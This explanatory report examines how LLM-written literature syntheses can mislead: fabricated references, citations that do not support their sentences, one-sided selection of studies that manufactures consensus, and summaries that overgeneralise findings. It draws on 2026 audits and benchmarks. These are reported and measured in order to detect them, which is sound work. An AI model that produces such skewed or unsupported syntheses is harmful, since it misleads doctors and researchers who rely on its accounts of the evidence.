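# Faithfulness of LLM-written literature syntheses: manufactured consensus and selective citation

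## What is an AI literature synthesis, and when is it faithful?

A literature synthesis states what a body of studies, taken together, shows about a question. Doctors rely on syntheses to choose treatments, and researchers use them to learn what is already known in their field. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too, in minutes rather than months and with a citation after nearly every claim.

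A synthesis can mislead readers even if they open every cited paper and find a passage that supports the sentence citing it. The synthesis may leave out studies that disagree, or draw a firmer conclusion than the studies allow. Knowing how the tools work and how specialists combine conflicting studies helps explain how this happens.

### How a tool turns a question into a cited text

Suppose someone asks whether a certain drug shortens the common cold. The tool first turns the question into search queries. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), which describes a research system built from several cooperating models, calls this step query planning. The system splits a complex question into simpler ones that it can search for. Wording matters even at this step, because a search for the drug's "benefits" can bring up different papers than a search for its "effect".

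Next, a search engine or a database of papers returns a ranked list, and the tool chooses which items to open based on little information. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), each search result consists of a title, a web address and a snippet of text, and the model sees the full page only if it fetches it. As a result, the tool may never read a trial whose title seems irrelevant.

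The tool extracts relevant information from the pages it opens, such as the finding and perhaps the number of participants or a caveat. Some systems split this work between agents. In the multi-agent design above, "reader" agents extract information from sources, an "aggregator" merges their extracts into a short report on each sub-task, and an "orchestrator" checks for gaps and then either starts more searches or passes the material to a "writer". Because the readers and the aggregator both condense the material, a caveat such as "only in patients under forty" reaches the writer only if both keep it.

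The tool then drafts the text and attaches citations, though not always in that order. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and classified the methods partly by when the system retrieves the evidence. The most common approach is to retrieve sources first and write from them. Other systems write first and then look for a source for each claim, and a few retrieve sources while writing. The order affects balance, because a search for sources to support a finished sentence is unlikely to turn up papers that contradict it.

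### Memory, supplied documents and research agents

A chatbot with no access to documents answers from patterns stored in its parameters during training. It can produce references this way, but it has no sources to check them against, and some are fabricated citations, which are references to works that do not exist.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents, pastes the best-matching passages into the model's input, and instructs the model to answer from them. Contrary to a common assumption, standard RAG does not come with citations; developers have to add a mechanism that links the output to the retrieved documents, as Schreieder and colleagues point out. A user can also skip the search and paste in a chosen set of papers, which is useful for testing because the tester then knows exactly what the model was given.

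A deep research agent plans searches, reads sources over many steps and writes a cited report. Simple RAG retrieves once, whereas the agent repeats a cycle that *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) summarises as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. OpenAI released such an agent in February 2025. A year later, it let users restrict the agent's searches to sites they trust, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Google, Perplexity and Elicit offer similar products, and there are open systems built for scientific papers, such as OpenScholar. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes Anthropic's version, in which one agent plans the work and creates others that search in parallel.

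The bare loop is easy to write down. In the formalisation that *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* gives, the agent has three possible actions: search the web, fetch a page, stop. Its fetching builds up a pool of documents $\mathcal{D} = \{d_1, \ldots, d_n\}$, and the report $r$ is a function of the question $q$ and that pool:

$$r = f_\theta(q, \mathcal{D})$$

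where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The same paper grades a report on three things together: whether $\mathcal{D}$ supports its facts, whether it is consistent across the sources in $\mathcal{D}$, and whether it completes the task that $q$ sets. None of the three directly compares $\mathcal{D}$ with the literature outside it. An agent that happened to fetch only the favourable trials could therefore score well, unless the grader's idea of a complete answer included the missing ones.

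### How specialists combine studies that disagree

Medicine has the most developed methods for this problem and supplies much of the vocabulary. A systematic review finds, grades and combines all eligible studies by a method fixed in advance. The best-known producer is Cochrane, an international non-profit network founded in 1993, whose handbook for reviewers is a standard reference. Cochrane reviewers set out the question, eligibility criteria and methods in a public protocol before they search, so that they cannot change the rules once they know which studies would qualify. A full review often takes more than two years after the protocol is published, according to *Introduction*, the handbook's opening chapter (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024).

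Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a training presentation, lists ten steps in a review. Searching, collecting data and presenting results have obvious counterparts in a research agent. A basic search-and-fetch loop does not include setting eligibility criteria before the search or assessing each study for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or conduct that could skew its result in one direction. An agent will perform these two steps only if its instructions or its own plan call for them.

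When the studies report comparable numbers, reviewers usually pool them in a meta-analysis. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe the core of it as a weighted average,

$$\frac{\sum_i Y_i W_i}{\sum_i W_i}, \qquad W_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}$$

where $Y_i$ is the effect that study $i$ estimated and $SE_i$ is its standard error, a measure of how imprecise the estimate is. Large studies tend to have small standard errors, so they count for more.

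The natural alternative for most people is vote counting, which means tallying the studies for and against and siding with the majority. In an invented example where this goes wrong, one large trial finds that a drug shortens a cold by 1.0 day, with a standard error of 0.2. Four small trials each find that it lengthens a cold by 0.2 days, with a standard error of 0.8. The vote is four to one against the drug. But the large trial has a weight of 25 and each small one a weight of about 1.6, so the weighted average is 0.76 days shorter, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.1 days. The four small trials were too imprecise to distinguish a slight harm from a useful benefit.

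Vote counting is even worse when only statistically significant results count as successes. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call that practice "unacceptable" and give the example of two studies that estimate exactly the same effect, only one of which is large enough for the effect to reach significance. The count records one success and one failure even though the studies agree. McKenzie and Brennan do accept a count by direction of effect when studies report only the direction, but such a count can address only whether there is any evidence of an effect. They also warn that people vote-count without noticing. A synthesis that says "most studies found" is reporting a vote count, and the reader usually cannot tell what rule produced it.

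Weighting by precision does nothing about quality, since a large trial with a broken design still gets a large weight. For that, Cochrane and more than a hundred other organisations use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. The rating has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. As Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, set out, evidence from randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, starts at high, and evidence from other designs normally starts at low. Reviewers then rate it down for any of five reasons:

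- risk of bias in the studies;
- inconsistency, when results differ widely and nobody can explain why;
- indirectness, when the studies examined somewhat different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question;
- imprecision, when the pooled estimate is compatible with quite different conclusions;
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished.

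Inconsistency lowers the rating only when it is unexplained. The chapter's example is surgery to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, which helps patients with symptoms and severe narrowing but appears to harm those with no symptoms and slight narrowing. Trials in the two groups would reach opposite results without contradicting each other, and a synthesis should report a separate answer for each group. A disagreement is a substantive conflict when differences in the studies' conditions do not explain it.

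The wording should then match the rating. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) offers templates in which a treatment "results in" a reduction when certainty is high, "likely" or "probably" does so when it is moderate, and "may" do so when it is low. When certainty is very low, the text should call the evidence uncertain. The paper illustrates the danger of leaving out certainty with a review of waiving fees for cataract surgery. The pooled estimate was that uptake nearly doubled, but the evidence was of low certainty. An author who reports the increase and omits the uncertainty leaves readers believing that waiving fees works, even without misreporting any study.

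### Faithfulness at three levels

The cataract example shows why "faithful" needs more than one meaning when the thing in question is a synthesis.

A synthesis is faithful at the sentence level if each statement matches the source it cites. Readers can test this property, called citation support, by opening the paper. A synthesis is faithful at the selection level if the studies it uses, as a set, represent the relevant literature. Selective citation is a failure at this level, in which one side gets a larger share of the citations than it has in that literature. A synthesis is faithful at the conclusion level if its overall answer has the direction and strength that the evidence warrants.

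Accuracy at the sentence level does not guarantee a representative selection of sources or a sound conclusion. If ten equally good trials split five to five, a synthesis can cite only the five favourable ones, describe each correctly, and conclude that the drug works. A representative selection does not guarantee a sound conclusion either. In the invented cold example, a synthesis could cite all five trials accurately and conclude that the drug does not help because most found no benefit, without weighing the evidence from each trial.

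The levels also differ in what a tester needs. To check a sentence, the tester needs the sentence and its source. To check selection, the tester needs a reference for what the literature contains, such as the studies included in a systematic review, and people can disagree about which studies belong in that literature. To check the conclusion, the tester needs a defensible view of the right answer, which is the hardest of these to get when the question is disputed.

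Manufactured consensus occurs when a synthesis concludes that the relevant studies agree on a question when they actually disagree. This may happen because the synthesis selects studies from only one side, or because it cites both sides but ignores one in its conclusion. The opposite error, false balance, is presenting a question as open when the evidence clearly favours one answer. A tool that ended every synthesis with "findings are mixed" would never manufacture a consensus, but it would be useless on every question that research has settled. If a test penalises only one of these errors, a tool can score well by committing the other.

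### LLM judges and how to read their agreement with people

A single report may contain dozens of citations, and a comparison of several tools may involve thousands. Few research groups can pay experts to read them all, so many use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's output. The judge might receive a sentence and the passage it cites, with instructions to answer "supported", "partly supported" or "not supported". Its labels are useful only to the extent that they match those of careful people, which researchers usually test by having people label a sample of the same items.

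Raw agreement is a poor measure of the match. Suppose people mark 90 of 100 citations as supported. A judge that answers "supported" every time, without reading anything, agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept the same overall proportions of labels but assigned them independently. For the lazy judge both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. Suppose a second judge marks 90 of the 100 items as supported, as people do, but not exactly the same 90, and it also agrees with people on 90 items. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If the labels had been split evenly, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of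 0.8.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. By a widely used convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and above that as almost perfect. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and comparing a judge's kappa with the kappa between two human experts on the same items is more informative. If the experts reach only 0.6 with each other, a judge that reaches 0.6 with them is doing about as well as can be expected. Even a high kappa does not show that the judgments are correct. If a judge and its human checkers look only at the cited passage, they will all miss the study that the synthesis left out.

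## How do synthesis errors differ from fabricated citations?

A fabricated citation is a fault in a single reference, and anyone can expose it by searching for the title. A synthesis error misrepresents a body of studies, and checking every reference may not reveal it. Several other faults lie between these two, and one hypothetical example can illustrate them all.

Suppose ten studies have tested a treatment for chronic back pain. Five found benefit, three found no effect and two found harm. All ten are equally large and well conducted, and no difference in patients or doses explains the split. A model writes that "studies consistently show benefit" and cites three of the five studies that found benefit.

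That sentence is wrong even if the treatment helps a little on average, because "consistently" means that the studies agree, and half of them found no benefit. If the harms were as large as the benefits, a meta-analysis would still show a small average benefit, three tenths of what the favourable studies found.

### Six faults, from easiest to hardest to detect

The easiest fault to detect is a citation to a paper that does not exist. In the example, the model would cite an eleventh trial that nobody ran. Such references can look convincing. *GhostCite* (2026) explains that a model combines authors, venues and terms that are likely for the field, in the rigid format that all references share. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a fabricated reference to a paper on single-session mental-health treatment that is missing from every index. The listed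 lead author does work on that subject and has published with the listed co-authors, the page range suits the volume, and the DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) begins the way that journal's DOIs do.

The next fault is citing a real paper on an unrelated topic, which a reader can usually spot from the abstract. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a published sentence about organic materials in electronics that cites a study of moth pheromones. An error in the DOI system had led thousands of unrelated papers to cite the moth study.

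A cited paper can also be relevant without supporting the sentence that cites it. The model might cite one of the three no-effect studies as evidence of benefit, and a reader would have to read the results to notice. In another case that Liu and colleagues found, researchers justified running three focus groups by citing a paper that supposedly recommended that number. The paper made no recommendation and only reported how many groups other researchers had used, which ranged from 1 to 96.

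An error is harder to catch when the cited source supports a weaker claim than the one in the text. For example, a synthesis might cite a favourable study that measured pain for six weeks as evidence of lasting relief. The study covers the right subject and its result points in the right direction, so the reader has to compare the exact wording of the synthesis with that of the study.

Liu and colleagues measured part of this ordering using 1,453 citations, each paired with the passage it relies on. About a third were correct, and the rest contained faults, most of them introduced on purpose. Eight language models labeled each citation as correct or as having one of nine faults. Their F1 scores combine the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. When the models reasoned before answering, they scored 0.92 to 0.99 on citations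 whose source contained no support, such as the moth paper. They scored only 0.28 to 0.53 on claims broader than the source and 0.19 to 0.43 on claims that the source supported only in part, though the dataset has just 25 of the latter. Liu and colleagues class the focus-group case as a general finding presented too narrowly, a category on which the models scored 0.17 to 0.52. A relevant paper that does not support its sentence can therefore be as hard to catch as one that supports a weaker claim.

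Classifying an error is harder for the models than detecting one. When Liu and colleagues reduced the labels to correct or incorrect, every model averaged above 0.89. Those averages are not quite consistent with the rest of the paper, because a top score of 0.86 on correct citations would cap them at 0.93, and most are higher. The gap between the easy and hard categories is more reliable than the exact scores.

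The last two faults leave every individual citation intact, so a dataset of single citations cannot contain them. One of these faults is a one-sided selection of studies, as in the back-pain sentence. A model that picked three of the ten studies at random would get three favourable ones 1 time in 12, so testers need to look at many syntheses, because a single lopsided one is only weak evidence that the model is biased.

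The other error is to select studies fairly but overstate how much they agree. The model might cite all ten studies, report each result correctly, and still end with "overall, studies consistently show benefit". If that sentence has no citation, a checker that compares sentences with their cited sources cannot check it.

| Check | Cites three favourable studies | Cites all ten, same conclusion |
|---|---|---|
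| Reference lookup: does each cited paper exist? | Passes | Passes |
| Sentence-level support: did each cited study find what the text reports? | Passes | Passes |
| Comparison with the whole literature: do the cited studies match its 5–3–2 split? | Fails (3–0–0) | Passes |
| Comparison with the whole literature: does the conclusion match the evidence? | Fails | Fails |

A strict reader might fail the first version at the sentence level, because three trials cannot establish what "studies consistently" find. But a check that only compares the sentence with the cited papers will pass it, without testing whether the wider literature supports it. The check in the bottom row needs the most judgment. For example, if the two studies that found harm had been badly run, a tester would have to decide how much to discount them.

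### Two audits of references that do not exist

Two large audits published in 2026 counted fabricated references in scientific papers. They measured how often authors left such references in their papers, whether or not an AI tool wrote the text, so their rates are not error rates for AI tools.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of scholarly work, and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources such as websites and cleaned up garbled titles. After another search, 1.54% remained unmatched, and the team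 looked for these in Google Scholar.

Some of the unmatched titles were real, because catalogues miss obscure journals and software misreads reference lists. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the unmatched rate before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess, without labelling any individual reference as fake. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Extending the trend to December, they estimated 146,932 non-existent references for 2025, a figure they call conservative.

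The method assumes that nothing else made titles harder to trace after 2022. Manuscripts with stronger linguistic signs of AI writing had more untraceable references, which supports the method. The excess was also spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few worthless ones. Checks before publication caught few of the references. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of them remained in the journal versions.

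Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the other audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026, and beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reprints much of it. They checked 97.1 million references from 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, dated January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Each reference had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to a record in the main biomedical index. Software compared each reference with the record under its number. A language model then screened out mismatches with innocent causes, such as shortened titles, and the team searched four databases for the rest. They classified a reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained it, and as a reference error if the paper existed under a different number.

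This procedure found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose more than twelvefold, from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries blind and found that the system's precision was 91%. Review articles, which synthesise other work, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

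Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 non-existent references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz's team found in three years. Much of the gap probably comes from the identifier rule. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so many would have been among the 23% of references that Topaz's team left out. The team also did not estimate how many fabrications its system missed. Its *Lancet* figure is best treated as a minimum, and it is more reliable for the trend than for the total.

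Several tools now run this kind of lookup on individual manuscripts. Naddaf and Quill describe CheckIfExist, an open-source program that searches scholarly databases for a reference, and bibCheck, which also detects retracted papers. Companies also screen submissions for publishers and conferences. One of them, GPTZero, checked more than 700,000 citations in submissions to a 2026 machine-learning conference and flagged 9,000 for people to examine.

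People still need to check what the tools flag because the tools raise false alarms. For Naddaf and Quill's investigation, a tool called Veracity ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by suspicion, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the top 100 by hand. They confirmed an invalid reference in 65, found that the references in 22 were genuine, and could not settle the other 13. Looking up references may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that don't exist, created only because other papers cited them.

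### Why a lookup cannot count synthesis errors

A program can count fabricated citations across millions of papers because each reference either exists or does not, and the program can check each one separately by looking up its title in a catalogue. Zhao and colleagues call citation verification "among the easiest hallucination detection problems". They also had a convenient baseline, because careful authors almost never cite a paper that does not exist.

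One-sidedness is a property of a set of citations, and it can be detected only by comparing the set with studies that the text may never mention. Looking up the three references in the back-pain sentence correctly finds no errors. To catch the problem, a program would have to work out which question the sentence answers, find the other seven studies, record the direction of each result, and decide what a fair account would be. No catalogue lists the studies that bear on a given sentence, so someone has to compile that list for each question, as Cochrane's reviewers do.

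Two competent people might also build different lists. One might exclude a study of patients who had already had surgery, or they might disagree about a study in which pain improved but mobility did not. People rarely disagree in this way about whether a paper exists.

Synthesis errors are also harder to measure against a baseline. Zhao and colleagues could subtract the failures of earlier years because those were mostly clerical. If human authors also cite selectively, the rate before ChatGPT would not reflect only innocent error, and comparing later years with it would show only how much better or worse the problem had become.

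### Does retrieval reduce the other errors?

Retrieval reduces fabrication because the model can copy a reference from a retrieved record instead of composing one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts a 2023 test in which Walters and Wilder found that, without retrieval, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist.

Search alone did not eliminate invented citations. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten search-equipped systems, most of them 2025 models or older. They counted an address as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy from any date. They found that 3% to 13% were invented, although this measure would also count real pages that the archive never saved. Google's deep research agent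 had the highest rate, 13.3%, or roughly 15 of the about 113 addresses it cited per question. OpenAI's agent had a rate of only 3.5%, so a high rate is not inevitable in agents.

When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models urlhealth, a tool that tests whether a web address works, dead links fell below 1% in all three. The models themselves have also improved. *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Vladimir Gubailovsky, 2026), a news report in Russian, describes a Stanford study that retested 50 published quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The study found that the newest models hardly invent references any more.

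Fabricated references in published papers nevertheless kept rising during the period both audits cover. Topaz's team attributes the sharp rise from mid-2024 partly to the months journals take to publish. Publication delay cannot fully explain it, because preprints appear soon after submission and Zhao's team found the steepest growth in preprints at about the same time. Zhao's team suggests that AI search and research assistants, which automate citing, may have contributed. A tool that fabricates a smaller share of its references can still add more fabricated references to the literature if many more people use it.

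The evidence on the remaining faults is thinner. Rao and colleagues tested whether an address works, not whether the page supports the claim. Aljamaan and Malki (2024) did check relevance in an older study, *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*. They gave medical questions to six chatbots and scored the 500 references that five of them produced. Elicit and SciSpace, two tools built around literature search, had negligible problems overall, so retrieval seems to have helped with relevance as well as existence. Across all the tools, however, 61.6% of references were irrelevant to the question, while only 33.8% had false titles. Retrieval should also help models cite papers that support specific sentences, since the model has the passage to work from, but current tools still cite papers that do not support their sentences.

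There is no similar reason to expect retrieval to produce a balanced selection. With retrieval, a search engine's ranking determines the choice of studies instead of the model's memory, and a ranking can also favour one side. In the back-pain example, a search that put the favourable studies first would remove the invented eleventh trial but leave the same three citations and the same false "consistently". The reader would also lose a warning sign, because a lookup can catch an invented reference.

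Zhao and colleagues found one sign that AI use may also skew which real papers get cited. They took papers with untraceable references and compared the valid references in them with the reference lists of similar papers. The valid references leaned towards more productive and more highly cited authors. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models recommend prominent scholars even when every recommended paper exists. However, the comparison concerns scholars' prominence, not which side they take on a disputed question, and the people who wrote the papers may have chosen some of the references themselves.

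## Do the cited papers support the sentences that cite them?

A program can quickly check whether a cited paper exists by looking up its title, but checking whether the paper supports a sentence requires reading both. Researchers have automated this second check too, and they find that even tools that invent almost no sources often cite real papers for claims that those papers support only partly or not at all.

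### How a sentence-level check works

Suppose a synthesis contains the sentence "The drug shortened colds by a day and caused no serious side effects", with two trials cited at the end. The checker first splits the sentence into two claims, one about duration and one about safety. It pairs each claim with both cited trials and fetches their text. An LLM judge then compares each claim with the source text and labels the claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted, or not addressed.

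Some tests use fewer labels. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) uses only "yes", "partial" and "no", so a trial that found the opposite of the claim can get the same label as a paper about something else. A count of "no" labels therefore mixes misreported findings with links to unrelated papers.

Faults in the early steps can distort the final count. Jeong's first run to fetch records recorded temporary server refusals as missing papers, which inflated the number of fabricated citations more than tenfold. Another bug left about 11% of the extracted claims as bare fragments of references, so the judge had no claim to assess and returned "no" by default. Jeong fixed both problems before calculating the final rates.

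The check is also harder when a citation names a whole paper rather than a specific passage, because the checker has to find the relevant passage and may miss it. Of the 134 papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 43% dealt with citations to whole documents, 40% with citations to paragraphs, and only 12% with citations to single sentences.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two numbers summarise the labels. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources back. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. If a synthesis makes 20 claims and its sources back 15 of them, and if 24 of its 30 citations support their claims, then

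$$\text{recall} = \frac{15}{20} = 0.75, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{24}{30} = 0.80$$

The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.77.

A factual claim with no citation lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. A tool that cited only its three safest claims out of 20 could therefore have perfect precision and a recall of 0.15. Adding loosely related papers to a well-supported claim lowers only precision.

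Later benchmarks adapted these measures from ALCE, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023 to test whether models can write text with citations. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) follow ALCE and also test whether each citation is necessary, by checking whether the sentence would be less well supported without it.

Other benchmarks changed the scoring rules. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examine ScholarQA-CS2, which tests research agents on computer-science questions. The benchmark counts a citation towards precision if the source supports the claim even partly, but counts a claim towards recall only if its sources support it fully. If every claim in a report had a single citation that partly supported it, the report would score 1 for precision and 0 for recall.

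ScholarQA-CS2 also computes precision for each claim and then averages over the claims. If one claim has nine good citations and another has a single bad one, pooling all ten citations gives 0.9, while averaging over the two claims gives 0.5. Scores from two benchmarks can therefore differ widely even when the tools perform equally well.

### What the main tests found

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used a program called SourceCheckup to check whether LLMs' medical answers were supported by the sources they cited. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported. When GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements still lacked support. Doctors' independent assessments supported these results.

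The figure for responses sounds worse than the figure for statements partly because one unsupported statement fails the whole response. A ten-statement answer with nine supported statements counts the same as one with none. The rate per statement better indicates how often a given sentence will mislead.

Retrieval greatly improved citation accuracy in tests by Asai and colleagues. Their system, OpenScholar, searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, criticises and revises it, and then checks the citations. They tested it on questions that researchers wrote in computer science, biomedicine, physics and neuroscience, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. GPT-4o without retrieval had a citation F1 below 1 out of 100 on all four sets of questions that needed several papers, largely because most of the papers it listed did not exist. With passages from OpenScholar's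 collection, it scored 22 to 36. The full OpenScholar system scored 38 to 52 when GPT-4o wrote the answers and 46 to 63 when Llama 3.1 70B did.

The GPT-4o version of OpenScholar answered computer-science questions more correctly than a much smaller model that the team had trained for the task, but its citations were worse. It scored 57.7 against 51.1 for correctness, and 39.5 against 47.9 for citation F1.

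Asai and colleagues report that OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts, even though these scores look poor. Human authors also cite papers that do not support their sentences, so a score of 100 is not a realistic baseline.

Jeong's benchmark is closer to disputed literatures because it consists of 12,553 unsettled biomedical research questions. Three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, answered questions using up to ten rounds of searches in biomedical databases. Only about 35 of their 4,863 citations, or 0.7%, pointed to sources that don't exist.

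However, many of the citations to real papers were wrong. In one answer about mRNA vaccines, a model reported that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 stayed at about 91%, but the PubMed record it cited was for an eye study that doesn't mention vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its text.

Jeong had GLM-5.1, and then Claude Opus 4.7, judge every real citation from its title and abstract.

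| Verdict on real citations | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | GLM-5.1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not support | 13.1% | 20.2% | 56.7% | 15.9% |
| Does not support (second judge) | 7.6% | 13.0% | 64.9% | 10.6% |
| Partly supports | 45.8% | 49.9% | 39.2% | 46.7% |
| Supports | 41.2% | 29.8% | 4.1% | 37.4% |
| Number of real citations | 3,342 | 1,210 | 97 | 4,649 |

The overall rate of 15.9% mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied nearly three quarters of the citations. Weighting each model equally would raise the rate to about 30%, but that figure depends heavily on GLM-5.1's 97 citations. The separate rates for Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 are more informative than either average.

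The audit also covers only the citations that the models gave. On a set of 1,969 questions, DeepSeek-V4 cited sources in 38.5% of its answers and GLM-5.1 in 3.9%. The table is therefore evidence about precision but not recall.

A reader could not have spotted the wrong citations by looking for poorly supported answers. Jeong separately scored whether each answer backed its main claims with real evidence, and found no detectable link between that score and whether the answer contained a wrong citation. Of the well-grounded answers with a wrong citation, 73% also had a citation that supported its claim.

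The worst result came from reference answers that Jeong never meant to test, which a language model had written to help draft the marking criteria. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, but in a sample of roughly 360 citations, about 74% did not support the claims they were attached to. The second judge found almost the same rate on a subset. Any benchmark that uses model-written answers and their citations as an answer key could be marking good citations wrong.

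Deep research agents have similar problems. Wong, Ong and colleagues review the use of these tools in medicine in *Deep Research Agents* (2026). They describe a test in which Keplinger and colleagues had five agents write a dermatology review. OpenAI's agent had the most accurate references, with about 95% identifiable, but more than half of its cited statements contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresentation of the source. Wong and colleagues also cite a study that found the same product's citation precision was above 90%. This may be consistent with the errors in the dermatology review, because a paper can support the main point of a sentence that gets a detail wrong.

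There is less evidence on newer models. Asai ran GPT-5 on an earlier version of the computer-science benchmark for *Nature*, and Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* quotes the scores. With web access, GPT-5 scored 55%, compared with 54% for scientists and 57% for OpenScholar. These are correctness scores, and citation support is only one component, so GPT-5 could match the scientists overall and still cite worse. Jeong also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions, where they did far better than the open models, but audited only the open models' citations. The error rates above are therefore not estimates for the best models of late 2026.

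### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A sentence can cite the right paper and still overstate its findings. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) isolated this problem by giving models one text at a time, so neither search nor the choice of sources could affect the result. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles.

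They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion. A model might drop the quantity or the group, turning a result about the study's participants into one about patients in general. It might change the past tense to the present, so that a finding from one sample reads as a general fact. Or it might turn a description into a recommendation.

One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were on certain other treatments. LLaMA 3.3 70B left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

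Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary of each, the number of summaries containing one was 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 41 with ChatGPT-4.5, 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3. With the older Claude 2, it was 19.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts. That is a little generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose odds of a broad conclusion were about 2.3 times those of the abstracts, a difference that narrowly missed significance. ChatGPT-4.5 performed almost identically, at about 2.4 times, but its difference was narrowly significant. Both models did much better than ChatGPT-4o or LLaMA 3.3.

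Most models did worse when instructed not to introduce inaccuracies. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee could only speculate about the cause.

They also compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with human-written summaries of 100 medical articles. The human summaries came from NEJM Journal Watch, in which experts summarise new research for doctors, and did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

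Odds 4.85 times as high can mean a much smaller difference in frequency. If 30% of human summaries were too broad, about 68% of the models' summaries would be, a little over twice as many. The 4.85 is also an average, and estimates for individual models vary widely, with about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its API and 29 for DeepSeek. The human summaries were written by doctors for doctors, which makes them a demanding comparison, and university press offices might have done worse.

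Peters and Chin-Yee measured how conclusions were worded, not whether they were true. They count a summary as broader than the abstract if it says that caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" a type of irregular heartbeat when the abstract says that it "did not". Many readers would not mind that change, and a large trial may justify it. Omitting the doses and time limits from the dulaglutide result is more serious. The study therefore supports the claim that models differ from each other and from experts better than it supports any estimate of how often their summaries would mislead a doctor.

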